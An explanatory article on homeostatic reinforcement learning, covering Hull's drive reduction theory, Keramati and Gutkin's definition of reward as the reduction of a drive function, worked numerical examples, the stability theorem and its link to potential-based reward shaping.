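# Homeostatic reinforcement learning: models that define reward as the reduction of internal deficits

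## Drive reduction, homeostasis and reinforcement learning

Homeostatic reinforcement learning is a family of mathematical models of motivation. In these models, an outcome such as a meal or a drink is rewarding to the extent that it moves the body toward the condition it needs, and an animal or artificial agent learns from experience how to obtain such outcomes. The models draw on two separate traditions. Physiologists and psychologists studied how living things keep their internal conditions steady, and in the 1940s the American psychologist Clark Hull based a theory of learning on that idea. Computer scientists later developed reinforcement learning, a class of algorithms that learn from reward. The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin combined the two traditions in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) and then at greater length in *Homeostatic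 reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014).

### Homeostasis and negative feedback

Homeostasis is the process by which an organism keeps variables such as temperature, blood sugar and water within narrow bounds while its surroundings change. The current values of these variables make up the internal state, written H, and their target values make up the set point, written H*.

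A thermostat does the same job for a single variable. If it is set to 20 °C and the room is at 17 °C, it detects an error of three degrees and switches on the heater. As the room warms, the error shrinks, and at 20 °C the heater switches off. Engineers call this negative feedback because the response opposes the deviation that triggered it. Classical models of homeostatic behaviour apply this scheme to whole animals. A fall in body water produces an error, the error causes the animal to drink, and drinking removes the error.

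The body need not store a set point the way a thermostat does. Some researchers instead describe a settling point, the level at which opposing processes balance, as a lake settles where inflow equals outflow. Keramati and Gutkin argue that the two descriptions are equivalent, because the balancing system can be described by an energy function whose lowest point serves as the set point.

### Hull's theory

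Hull, who worked at Yale, published *Principles of Behavior* in 1943. The book's central claim concerned reinforcement, which in psychology means the strengthening of a tendency to make a certain response to a certain stimulus. Hull held that what reinforces a response is the reduction of a drive, the state of arousal that a bodily need produces. A hungry rat presses a lever, food arrives, the hunger subsides, and the rat becomes more likely to press when it next sees the lever. (Modern models turn drive into a single number, D(H), that grows as the internal state moves away from the set point.)

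Hull revised his system constantly. The 1949 version, set out as eighteen postulates in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, ties reinforcement to a drop in the "receptor discharge characteristic of a need". Strictly, then, reinforcement depends on the sensory signal of the need, which may not track the need itself.

Drive had a second job in the theory. Its reduction built habits, and its current level determined how vigorously the animal acted on them. Hull wrote the strength of a learned response as a product:

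response strength = drive × stimulus intensity × incentive × delay factor × habit strength

Habit strength rises toward a ceiling as reinforced trials accumulate. Incentive grows with the amount of food, and the delay factor falls exponentially as the food comes later. Because the terms multiply, a rat with no drive does nothing, however strong its habit. In Hull's model, the drive of a rat without food peaks at about 59 hours, then declines to the threshold for any response at around 100 hours. It declines because Hull multiplies hunger by a separate term for exhaustion.

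This precision explains much of the theory's influence on psychology in the 1940s and 1950s. Around 1930 Hull had concluded that psychology was a natural science whose primary laws could be expressed in a moderate number of ordinary equations, and his postulates were an attempt to write them down. Beach (1959), in *Clark Leonard Hull*, judged that the system may have provoked more controversy and experiments than any other psychological theory of the century. The Society of Experimental Psychologists gave Hull its Warren Medal in 1945, and in the citation it praised the theory for containing the seeds of its own "possible final disproof".

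Drive reduction also offered a way to define reward without circularity. If reward is whatever animals seek, then saying that animals seek reward explains nothing. But an experimenter can measure a physiological deficit without first observing what the animal seeks.

### Why the theory declined

Several kinds of evidence contradicted drive reduction theory. Animals eat and drink before they have any detectable deficit, apparently to prevent one. Food that bypasses the mouth is often not rewarding. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) reviews an experiment in which hungry rats ran to a place where they could drink milk but walked slowly to a place where the milk went straight into the stomach. Money, or a light that predicts food, can act as a reward although neither reduces any bodily need. Animals also work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories.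 According to Zuckerman's *Theoretical Background*, psychologists in the 1950s began to treat curiosity as a primary drive whose source was novel stimulation rather than a deficit in the tissues.

Researchers have since used homeostatic models to reply to these objections, some replies being much better than others. The objection about money and cues was never quite as damaging as it sounds, because Hull stated in a corollary that a neutral stimulus that repeatedly accompanies reinforcement becomes reinforcing itself. But his theory lacked a good step-by-step account of how value travels backward from food to a cue such as a light.

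Berridge gives most weight to experiments from the 1960s in which researchers implanted electrodes in the brains of rats, mostly in the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in feeding. The rats worked eagerly to switch the current on. When the experimenters delivered the same current without requiring the rats to work for it, it made many of them start eating, drinking or mating. This contradicts Hull's account, which implies that current that increases hunger should be punishing and that rewarding current should stop the rats from eating.

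Other results supported the same conclusion. Rats do not eat more in a place where they have repeatedly been hungry, yet a cue for food can make them start eating when they are no longer hungry. Dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and became obese.

Incentive motivation theory, which replaced Hull's drive reduction theory, holds that hunger motivates eating mainly by making food more attractive, and comparatively little by being unpleasant. It keeps Hull's idea that an outcome's value depends on the state of the body, but drops his claim that the reward is the reduction of the deficit. Homeostatic reinforcement learning keeps both ideas, so the evidence against the second applies to it too.

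The evidence on drive reduction is more mixed than textbook accounts of Hull's fall suggest. Berridge, who favours the incentive view, describes recent work in which mice learned to avoid a flavour paired with artificial activation of hunger neurons, as expected if hunger is aversive. In another laboratory, however, mice worked to turn on the same type of neuron. In one study of thirst neurons, mice worked to turn the activation off. Berridge suspects that extreme or unnatural stimulation may explain some of the aversion.

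### Learning from reward

Computational reinforcement learning began with a different problem, which was how a system that receives only occasional rewards can find out which of its earlier actions led to them. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) gives the standard formulation. At each step the agent is in a state, a description of its situation, and chooses an action. The action leads to a new state and yields a reward, a number that may be positive, negative or zero. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. The agent's aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

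"Over time" needs a rule for comparing early and late rewards. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which reward loses weight with each step of delay. At γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that lies two steps ahead counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. The value of taking action a in state s, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from that point on:

Q(s, a) = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

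An agent that knew all these values would have an easy life, since it could simply take the highest-valued action each time. It has to estimate them instead. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton described in 1988, does this without waiting to see how everything turns out: the agent corrects each estimate with the help of the next one. In Q-learning, a widely used version from 1989, the correction is

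new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (best Q in the next state) − old Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets how much a single experience changes the estimate. The reward prediction error, in square brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted value now expected, minus the value expected before.

Suppose a thirsty rat walks to a water spout when a light comes on, and its current estimate of the value of walking when the light is on is 2. The walk brings no reward, so r = 0, but it puts the rat at the spout, where the best action, drinking, has a value of 10. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.7. Next time the error is 6.3 and the estimate rises to 3.33. If nothing else changes, the estimate approaches 9, where the error is zero and learning stops. The walk gains value even though no water arrives during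 it. Hull asserted this backward transfer in his corollary but lacked a good mechanism for it.

The reward prediction error matters to neuroscience because the activity of dopamine neurons appears to resemble it. These neurons, in the midbrain, fire in brief bursts, called phasic activity, when an animal receives unexpected food. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that this activity carries the prediction error. If so, a surprising reward should produce a burst, a fully predicted reward should produce no change, and the omission of a predicted reward should produce a dip. The signal reaches the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain where, under the same hypothesis, the brain stores links between stimuli and responses. Berridge instead argues that dopamine makes rewards and their cues attractive in the moment, which is distinct from both learning about them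 and enjoying them.

### The gap between the two traditions

The two bodies of theory have complementary gaps. A thermostat works because an installer has already connected it to a heater. An animal short of water has no such connection to a river, so it must learn where water is and how to get there, and keep up when these things change. Classical regulation models leave out this learning. Keramati and Gutkin criticized them in 2011 for assuming that the animal already knows how to respond to each deficit.

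Reinforcement learning supplies that missing piece but takes for granted what regulation models explain. The reward r in the equations above is given, usually as a fixed number for each outcome. A food pellet with a reward of 1 keeps that reward whether the rat is starving or has just eaten a large meal. This is not much of a problem for a programmer, who decides what the agent should pursue. But no one assigns rewards for an animal, so its brain has to construct them from what it senses, including the state of its body.

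Researchers had been partly connecting these ideas for decades. In 1974 Richard Sibly and David McFarland published a state-space approach to motivation, which represents an animal's condition as a point in a space with an axis for each relevant variable. Keramati and Gutkin class it with the regulation models, in which a deviation directly triggers a corrective response.

Roboticists approached the problem as engineers, since a machine with a battery has something like hunger. Moerland and colleagues trace the early work to Lola Cañamero, who built agents with internal drives in 1997 without using reinforcement learning, and to Sandra Gadanho and John Hallam, whose 1998 learning system had several internal variables. Its hunger rose with every step without resources, its pain with collisions, its restlessness with lack of progress and its temperature with heavy use of the motors. In 2006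 George Konidaris and Andrew Barto let an agent adjust the priority of its needs over time, so that it could seek a resource earlier if that resource was hard to find. These designs were attractive in practice because an agent with several needs switches between goals without anyone having to program the switch.

Another group of models, mostly from psychology and neuroscience, calculated the reward from food as a constant multiplied by the current level of deprivation. This accounts for why a hungry rat finds a pellet so rewarding, but it also implies that, at any given level of hunger, a meal twice the size is twice as rewarding, even when it is far more than the body can use.

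In 2011, Keramati and Gutkin proposed defining reward as the drive before an outcome minus the drive after it, where drive is a distance from the set point, and using this reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Under this definition, a meal that is too large loses reward because it overshoots the set point. They also argued that an agent maximising this reward keeps its internal state as stable as it can, so homeostatic regulation and reinforcement learning share one objective. In their 2014 paper, they restated the theory and simulated particular experiments, including some in which rats learned to counter a drug's effect on body temperature and others in which thirsty animals received water by mouth or directly into the stomach. In both papers, they limited the theory to rewards that have a regulatory system behind them and left social rewards and novelty as an open problem.

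## How a deficit becomes a reward

In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, what an animal will want, and how badly, depends on the shape of the drive function.

### The drive function

For an animal with several regulated variables, H is a list of values, h₁, h₂ and so on, and H* is a list of the matching targets. Both are points in a space with one axis per variable, so that water might run along one axis and salt along another. The drive measures the gap between the two points:

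D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The size of each variable's deviation from its set point is raised to the power n, and the drive is the m-th root of the sum. The drive is zero when every variable is at its set point, and it grows as any variable moves away in either direction. The exponents n and m are free parameters. If both equal 2, the drive is the straight-line distance from the set point.

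An outcome such as a drink changes the body by K, again a list with one entry per variable, and so moves the internal state from H to H + K. Its reward is the drop in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

An outcome that raises the drive has a negative reward, and the animal learns to avoid it.

Suppose n = 4 and m = 3, and a rat lacks only water. Its drive is the deficit raised to the power 4/3. At a deficit of 10 units, the drive is 21.5. Drinking two units of water reduces the deficit to 8 and the drive to 16.0, so the reward is about 5.5. At a deficit of 4, the same two units give a reward of about 3.8. If the rat is short of 10 units of water and 10 of salt, its drive is the cube root of 10⁴ + 10⁴, and the two units of water give a reward of only about 3.0. The table shows these cases and two others, with rewards calculated from unrounded drives.

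| Water deficit | Salt deficit | Water drunk | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 21.5 | 16.0 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 21.5 | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 27.1 | 24.2 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 6.3 | 10.9 | −4.6 |

The formula adds the terms for water, salt and temperature without weights, so the choice of units matters. With n = 4, recording temperature in tenths of a degree instead of degrees makes its term 10,000 times larger. Anyone who applies the function to a real animal has to scale the variables first, and that scaling is an assumption about which needs count most.

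### Four properties of the reward

Keramati and Gutkin derive four properties from this function. To see where they come from, let x be the water deficit, k the amount drunk (less than x) and c the combined contribution of all other needs to the sum. The reward is then

r = (xⁿ + c)^(1/m) − ((x − k)ⁿ + c)^(1/m)

A larger dose k gives a larger reward because it shrinks the second term and leaves the first unchanged. This holds for any positive values of the exponents.

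Deprivation raises the value of a given dose if the drive gets steeper with distance from the set point. For a single need, the drive is x^(n/m), where x is that distance, so it steepens only if n is greater than m. When it does, two units of water reduce the drive more in a very thirsty rat than in a slightly thirsty one, and are therefore more rewarding.

The same curvature produces risk aversion. Each further unit of water reduces the drive by less than the one before, because the curve flattens as the deficit shrinks. At a deficit of 10, two units are worth 5.5 and four are worth 10.6, slightly less than twice as much. An even chance of four units or nothing is therefore worth 5.3 on average, less than two units for certain. The effect is mild at this distance from the set point, and the rat would give up the gamble for a sure 1.95 units but not for 1.9. In a simulation, Keramati and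 Gutkin let an agent move between two compartments that supplied equal energy on average, just enough to replace what it spent, but with different amounts of risk. The agent learned to prefer the safer compartment because many small deviations are penalized less than a few drastic ones.

Because of the root, an unrelated need lowers the value of an outcome. Drinking two units at a deficit of 10 always reduces the sum inside the root by 10⁴ − 8⁴ = 5,904, however much salt the rat lacks. But the cube root rises more slowly as the sum grows, so the same reduction is worth less when a salt deficit has already made the sum large. This requires m to be greater than 1, because at m = 1 there is no root and water would be worth the same with or without a salt deficit. As examples from animals, Keramati and Gutkin cite calcium deficiency reducing the appetite for phosphorus and hunger inhibiting sexual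 behaviour.

Outcomes that serve different needs therefore become complements, which Keramati and Gutkin compare to cake and coffee. For the rat short of both water and salt, two units of either are worth 3.0. A salty broth that supplies two units of each is worth 7.0, more than the sum of 6.0.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, also present the reward curve as compatible with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. This is partly right, because losses weigh more than equal gains. At a deficit of 10, losing two units of water gives a reward of −5.9, while gaining two gives 5.5. But in prospect theory people tend to gamble when they face a loss, and the drive function implies the opposite. A certain loss of two units gives −5.9, while an even chance of losing four units or none gives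 −6.1 on average, so the agent accepts the certain loss. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledged in 2014 that their function does not reproduce this asymmetry between gains and losses.

All four properties, as stated, apply below the set point. Once a dose is large enough to take the animal past it, increasing the dose reduces the reward. For a rat with a water deficit of 4 units, doses of 2, 4, 6 and 8 give rewards of 3.8, 6.3, 3.8 and 0, and a dose of 10 gives −4.6. The total reward is negative whenever the dose exceeds twice the deficit. If the animal is already at its set point, any dose gives a negative reward, as Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues note in their model of salt appetite (*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, 2023).

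The pattern in those numbers comes from the function's symmetry: an excess of four units produces the same drive as a shortage of four. In real bodies, excess and shortage are rarely equally harmful. People have survived a ten-degree fall in core temperature, but a ten-degree rise is fatal. A more realistic drive function would need a different curve on each side of the setpoint.

### Which exponent has to be larger

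The published papers give different conditions on the exponents m and n. Keramati and Gutkin required n > m > 1 in 2014, but their 2011 paper gives m > n > 2 for the same formula, and the 2025 review gives m > n > 1.

The algebra supports the 2014 version. With other needs present, the curvature of the drive along the water axis has the same sign as

(n/m − 1)xⁿ + (n − 1)c

If n > m > 1, this is positive at every deficit, so both the deprivation effect and risk aversion follow. If m > n, the first term is negative, and the two properties hold only while other needs are large enough to outweigh it. For example, with the exponents swapped so that n = 3 and m = 4, a rat that is short only of water values two units at 0.87 when its deficit is 10 and at 1.15 when its deficit is 4, so it values water less when it is thirstier. At a deficit of 10, it also prefers the even gamble on four units or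 nothing, worth 0.89, to two units for certain.

The review may simply have swapped the letters. In Yoshida and colleagues' formula, m is the power inside the sum, and if n is the root, their condition is the same as the one from 2014. A swap doesn't explain the 2011 statement, because the formula above it has n inside the sum and m as the root. The 2014 paper has two other errors. It describes m = n = 1 as Euclidean distance, which requires m = n = 2, and its inequality for the effect of unrelated needs has the wrong sign, although the accompanying text is correct.

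Setting n equal to m also fails, because drive would then be a true distance. For a single need, two units of water would be worth exactly 2 at any deficit, and the model would predict neither a deprivation effect nor risk aversion. Drive has to grow faster than a distance to produce these two effects, although Keramati and Gutkin call it a distance.

### The older rule as an approximation

When the dose is small, drive reduction gives almost the same answer as the older rule of deprivation times a fixed value. The simplest case is n = 2 and m = 1, where the drive from a single need is the square of the deficit and the reward is

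x² − (x − k)² = 2xk − k²

For a small dose, k² is negligible and the reward is approximately 2xk, which is proportional to deprivation times magnitude. With other exponents, the reward for a small dose is still close to the dose multiplied by the slope of the drive at the current state, although the slope need not be proportional to the deficit. With n = 4 and m = 3, the slope is 4/3 times the cube root of the deficit. For two units of water at a deficit of 10, this approximation gives a reward of 5.7, compared with an exact value of 5.5.

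The approximation fails for large doses. At a deficit of 4, it gives ten units of water a reward of 21, but the exact reward is −4.6. An experimenter could in principle distinguish the two rules by offering a slightly deprived animal larger and larger portions, since reward should rise in a straight line with portion size under the approximation but rise and then fall under the exact rule.

Keramati and Gutkin point out that the multiplicative models, among which they count decision field theory and a neural model of conditioning called MOTIVATOR, also fail to produce risk aversion and competition between needs. No rule that makes reward proportional to the dose can produce risk aversion. Such a rule could produce competition between needs if its multiplier were the slope of the full drive function, because the slope along the water axis falls when the body is short of salt. The older models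 don't produce it because their multiplier depends only on the need that the outcome serves.

### What the drive could measure

So far, n = 4 and m = 3 have been chosen only for convenience. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed the free energy principle, a theory in which organisms act to avoid improbable states, objected to this when he reviewed Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper. In the reports published with the paper, he argued that ad hoc parameters such as n and m undermine the model's claim to be normative, that is, to derive behaviour by optimising some objective. The objection is reasonable but limited, because the directions of the four effects follow from n > m > 1 alone and only their sizes depend on the particular values.

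One way to make the exponents less arbitrary is to tie the drive to something biologists can measure independently. Hulme, Morville and Gutkin (2019), in *Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control*, review what simple constraints on the drive function can explain. According to Yoshida and colleagues, Hulme et al. argued that the function's properties are compatible with survival probability curves. Gutkin (2021), in *Integrating physiology and behaviour through homeostatically-regulated reinforcement learning*, argued that the drive function should be related to the organism's future viability and linked to population survival curves.

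On this reading, a drink is rewarding because it improves the animal's odds of staying alive. This would also explain the curvature, since losing a little water barely affects a well-hydrated animal but could kill a severely dehydrated one. However, if drive equalled the chance of dying, it would level off as death became nearly certain, because the probability of survival cannot fall below zero. The curve would bend the other way there, and an animal close to death would prefer risky options. Taking the logarithm of the survival probability can avoid this, since the logarithm keeps falling as the probability approaches zero.

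Keramati and Gutkin take a logarithm too, but of a different probability. In information theory the surprise of an event is −ln p, where p is its probability, so rarer events are more surprising. Suppose that evolution has confined a species to a limited range of internal states, and let p(H) be the probability of finding one of its members in state H. Their proposal is that

p(H) ∝ e^(−D(H))

Surprise then equals drive plus a constant, and the constant cancels in the reward, which is the difference between two drive values. In the example, the reward of 5.5 for two units of water means the rat has moved to a state about 250 times as probable as the one it left.

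Survival odds measure how likely an animal in a given state is to live, whereas surprise depends on how often animals of its kind are in that state. The two should be roughly related, because few living animals are in states that kill quickly. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution sets n, m and H*, and with them the probabilities. This answers Friston in principle, but the equation alone can't determine the exponents, because it converts every drive function of this form into a probability distribution. Determining them would require independent data, such as how much hydration varies among healthy members of a species.

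### Active inference

Active inference, the part of Friston's theory of surprise minimisation that deals with action, offers a rival account of homeostatic behaviour that needs no separate quantity called reward. In this account, the brain holds a model that predicts the signals it will receive from the body, and those predictions favour values that keep the animal alive. If the model predicts a body temperature of 37 °C and the senses detect 36 °C, the difference is a prediction error. Shivering or moving into the sun removes the error by warming the body to the predicted temperature. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2015) uses this framework to connect bodily regulation with theories of how animals learn associations.

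In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the brain must compute a reward and pass it to a learning algorithm, and the animal achieves stability only through what it learns from that reward. Keramati and Gutkin regard the free energy principle as describing the problem that the brain solves, and their own model as describing a procedure for solving it. Active inference relies on approximate Bayesian inference, so its simplifying assumptions limit how rational the animal can be, whereas in the homeostatic model the limits are those of the reinforcement learning algorithm.

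In his review, Friston disputed this division of labour, arguing that predictive coding, in which neurons pass on the errors in their predictions, could explain the same findings equally well and says more about mechanism. The four properties cannot distinguish the reward-based model from active inference, because a suitable choice of p(H) gives active inference the same curve. The reward-based model's advantage is its direct connection to decades of conditioning experiments and to the dopamine signal. Even so, Hulme and colleagues, one of whom helped to create homeostatic reinforcement learning, suggest that active inference models and explicit survival constraints could avoid several of its difficulties.

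### Set points and settling points

Defining reward as drive reduction requires a set point to measure from, and not everyone agrees that bodies have set points. Another reviewer of Keramati and Gutkin's paper called the distance from a set point a "convenient fiction" that did not correspond directly to any biological property. Bechtel and Bich, in *Situating homeostasis in organisms*, argue that the physiologists Claude Bernard and Walter Cannon understood regulation broadly, and that cyberneticists later narrowed it to negative feedback. Stevenson (2024), in *Defining the brain control of physiological stability*, discusses the limitations of Cannon's definition of set points.

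The main alternative is the settling point, which the lake illustrates. If water flows in at a constant rate a and flows out at a rate b times the level L, the level changes at the rate a − bL. It stops changing at L = a/b, even though no part of the lake represents that number.

The lake also shows how Keramati and Gutkin's claim of equivalence works. Define its energy function as

E(L) = (b/2) × (L − a/b)²

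The level always moves downhill on E, at a speed equal to the slope, until it reaches the minimum at a/b. E is the drive and a/b is the set point. The response to the reviewers gives body temperature as an example. Some neurons in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, fire faster as the body warms, while others are insensitive to temperature. The heat-sensitive cells excite the neurons that trigger heat loss and inhibit those that trigger heat production, and the insensitive cells do the reverse. These opposing inputs balance at about 37 °C, so the circuit keeps the body near that temperature without any single cell having to store it.

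The reply works for a system with one variable under constant conditions. With several interacting variables, the motion is only sometimes a simple descent on an energy function. The reviewer similarly objected that the route through the space of internal states matters and that some routes cannot be reversed. Changing conditions cause a more practical problem. If the inflow doubles, the lake settles at twice its former level, whereas a thermostat set to 20 °C keeps its target when the weather turns cold. If body weight behaves like the lake, a richer diet shifts the set point H* itself, and a meal that would have overshot the old set point can become rewarding. The drive function does not specify how H* would move. Keramati and Gutkin kept it fixed in 2014 and proposed, as a future extension, a set point that adapts to experience, which they thought could help to explain drug addiction and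 obesity.

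## Why seeking this reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin proved that if a rat discounts future rewards, the policy that collects the most discounted reward also minimizes the discounted sum of its future drives. They stated this theorem in 2011 and again in 2014. It means that the rat never gains by letting itself dry out before drinking, even though a drink is more rewarding when it is thirstier.

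### The proof

Suppose an animal starts with drive D₀, and its drive after each step is D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on until it reaches the set point, where the drive is zero. Each step earns the drive before it minus the drive after it, so

total reward = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice. D₁ appears with a minus sign at the end of the first step, and again, multiplied by γ, at the start of the second. Together the two terms make −(1 − γ)D₁. In the same way D₂ contributes −γ(1 − γ)D₂, and D₃ contributes −γ²(1 − γ)D₃. Collecting the terms gives

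total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The last bracket is the discounted sum of later drives. The animal cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is below 1, so the animal can raise its total reward only by making that sum smaller. The total cannot exceed D₀.

If γ = 0.9 and the drive falls from 10 to 5 to 0, the rewards are 5 and 5, and their discounted total is 5 + 4.5 = 9.5. The formula gives the same answer, 10 − 0.1 × 5. If the drive instead rises from 10 to 15 before falling to 5 and then 0, the rewards are −5, 10 and 5. Their discounted total is −5 + 9 + 4.05 = 8.05, which again matches the formula, 10 − 0.1 × (15 + 4.5). A rat that dehydrates itself in order to drink moves its drive from 0 to 10 and back to 0, for a total of −10 + 9 = −1.

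That last result assumes that every change in drive counts toward reward, including the slow rise between drinks. Suppose the drive function has n = 4 and m = 3, and a rat loses one unit of water per step and drinks one unit per step. If it drinks whenever its deficit reaches 1, each drink earns a reward of 1. If it lets the deficit reach 10 and then holds it between 9 and 10, each drink earns 2.8. The growing thirst before each drink is punished by the same amount, so the rat gains nothing by staying thirsty. But if the brain rewarded drinks and did not punish growing thirst, a patient rat would do better by staying thirsty. The theorem therefore requires deprivation to be aversive, which is one of the points on which the evidence from hunger and thirst neurons is mixed.

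Keramati and Gutkin prove the result only for paths that end at the set point, though a living body starts losing water again as soon as it has had enough. The proof doesn't need this restriction. If the animal goes on living and its drive stays below some limit, the term left over at the end of the sum shrinks to zero, and the same formula holds. It also holds when outcomes are uncertain, because an identity that is true of every path is true of their average.

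Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, proved a continuous-time version of this result for a body whose internal state drifts even when the agent does nothing. Reward becomes the rate at which drive falls, and the value of a policy is the current drive plus ln γ times the discounted integral of future drive. Here ln γ replaces the discrete-time factor −(1 − γ), and at γ = 0.9 the two are close, at −0.105 and −0.1. They also criticise the 2011 model for discounting by the number of actions instead of by elapsed time, so that a reward one long trek away loses no more value than a reward one sip away.

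### What discounting contributes

When γ = 1, the penalty on later drives disappears. The intermediate drives cancel in the sum, leaving only the starting drive minus the final drive, so the direct route and the detour both earn 10. An agent that doesn't discount therefore has no reason to avoid the detour. Keramati and Gutkin pointed out in 2011 that it also has no reason to warm itself before a cold spell it can foresee. They concluded that animals must discount future rewards to stay stable, and offered this as an explanation of why animals discount at all.

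In 2014, Keramati and Gutkin illustrated the point with an hour's walk over a hill, where height stands for drive. A walker who wants to minimise summed height, and cares more about the near future, goes down at once and stays at the bottom for as long as possible. They mistakenly claim that if the walker weights all moments equally, the summed height depends only on where the walk starts and ends. With equal weights, the later drives add up to 5 on the direct route above and 20 on the detour. The reward, which is the sum of the climbs and descents, does depend only on the endpoints.

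So the theorem needs discounting only because reward is defined as the reduction in drive. If an agent's reward at each step were the negative of its current drive, it would prefer the direct route even without discounting (γ = 1). Friston made a related objection in review, that in standard reinforcement learning the path matters with or without discounting, which is true of most rewards but not of reward defined as drive reduction.

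The discount factor γ also matters. At γ = 0.99 the direct route beats the detour by only 0.15, compared with 1.45 at γ = 0.9, and an animal with noisy estimates might not notice the difference. Heavy discounting causes a worse problem, because it can favor a route with a large spike in drive. Suppose a rat with a drive of 10 can either hold its drive at 5 for four steps and then reach the set point, or reach the set point immediately but suffer a spike to 30 on the fourth step. At γ = 0.9 the steady route earns 8.3 and the spike route 7.8. At γ = 0.5 the steady route earns 5.3 and the spike route 8.1, so the rat chooses the spike. This choice is optimal by the theorem's standard, even if a drive of 30 is dangerous.

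Keramati and Gutkin describe the best policy as the shortest path to the set point, but this holds only if the body's state can move freely in any direction. Yoshida and colleagues use fever as a counterexample. An infection disturbs the immune system, and a rise in temperature, itself a deviation, helps to restore it. Suppose that with a fever the drive goes from 10 to 14, then to 4, then to 0, and that without one it stays at 10 for three steps before falling to 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward is 8.2 with the fever and 7.3 without it, so the agent should accept the higher temperature.

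Keramati and Gutkin also make too broad a claim in the 2014 paper when they state that their results hold for any form of discounting, including hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. The route does matter under any form, but maximising reward is exactly equivalent to minimising deviation only if each step of delay shrinks value by the same factor. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a path with drives of 10, 4, 0 gives a total reward of 8, and a path with drives of 10, 0, 10, 0 gives 8.3. The sums of the later drives, discounted the same way, are 4 and 5, so the agent that maximises reward picks the path with more deviation. This is awkward for a theory of animals, whose choices usually fit hyperbolic curves better than exponential ones.

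The theory predicts that an animal offered one outcome that lowers the drive by 5 and another that raises it by 5 will take the helpful one first. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward is 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 in that order and −0.5 in the reverse order. This is a weak test of the theory, because an animal with fixed rewards of 5 and −5 would choose the same order if it discounted at all.

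### The link to reward shaping

Programmers often speed up learning by giving an agent extra rewards for progress, a practice known as shaping. But the agent may then pursue these rewards instead of the goal. If it gets a bonus for each step toward the goal but no penalty for each step away, it can collect bonuses forever by going back and forth.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The programmer assigns every state a number called its potential, and the bonus for a step is γ times the new state's potential minus the old state's potential. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, their paper, shows that this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, and that any other kind can change it unless one assumes more about the task. Without discounting, the bonuses around any closed loop must add up to zero, which is the intuition given in course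 slides from Brown University (2024).

Now let the potential be minus the drive, and write D for the drive before a step and D′ for the drive after it. The shaping bonus is then D − γD′, and drive-reduction reward splits into two parts:

D − D′ = (D − γD′) − (1 − γ)D′

The first part is pure shaping, and the second is a penalty proportional to the new drive. The table shows this split for the two routes from the earlier example, with γ = 0.9.

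| Step | Reward | Shaping bonus | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route, 10 to 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Direct route, 5 to 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Detour, 10 to 15 | −5 | −3.5 | 1.5 |
| Detour, 15 to 5 | 10 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Detour, 5 to 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The discounted bonuses add up to 10 on both routes, so they cannot affect which is better. Subtracting the summed penalties of 0.5 and 1.95 gives the totals of 9.5 and 8.05.

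An animal rewarded for relief therefore has the same best policy as one punished at every moment in proportion to its need. Hull's claim that relief is what reinforces behaviour makes no difference to what a perfectly trained, exponentially discounting animal would do, so an experimenter would have to look for evidence of it in how the animal learns, or in its brain. The choice of formula does seem to affect learning in artificial agents. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida et al., 2021) compared several homeostatic rewards and found that the difference of drives performed best.

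*Precision medicine as a control problem* (2018), which used reinforcement learning to find treatments for simulated sepsis, gives a reason for this. If the potential equals the true value of each state, the values that remain to be learned are all zero. The closer the potential is to the true values, the less the agent must learn from distant consequences. The sepsis model used the negative of the total damage to the patient as its potential, so its reward for reducing damage has the same form as drive reduction.

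### How the reward treats death

An agent receives no reward after it dies. It also receives no reward while its drive stays constant, because reward comes from changes in drive. Dying at drive D therefore scores the same as living at drive D forever.

The same conclusion follows from the penalties. At γ = 0.9, a permanent drive of 10 incurs a penalty of 1 per step, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that dies at a drive of 10 loses the chance to earn that 10 back.

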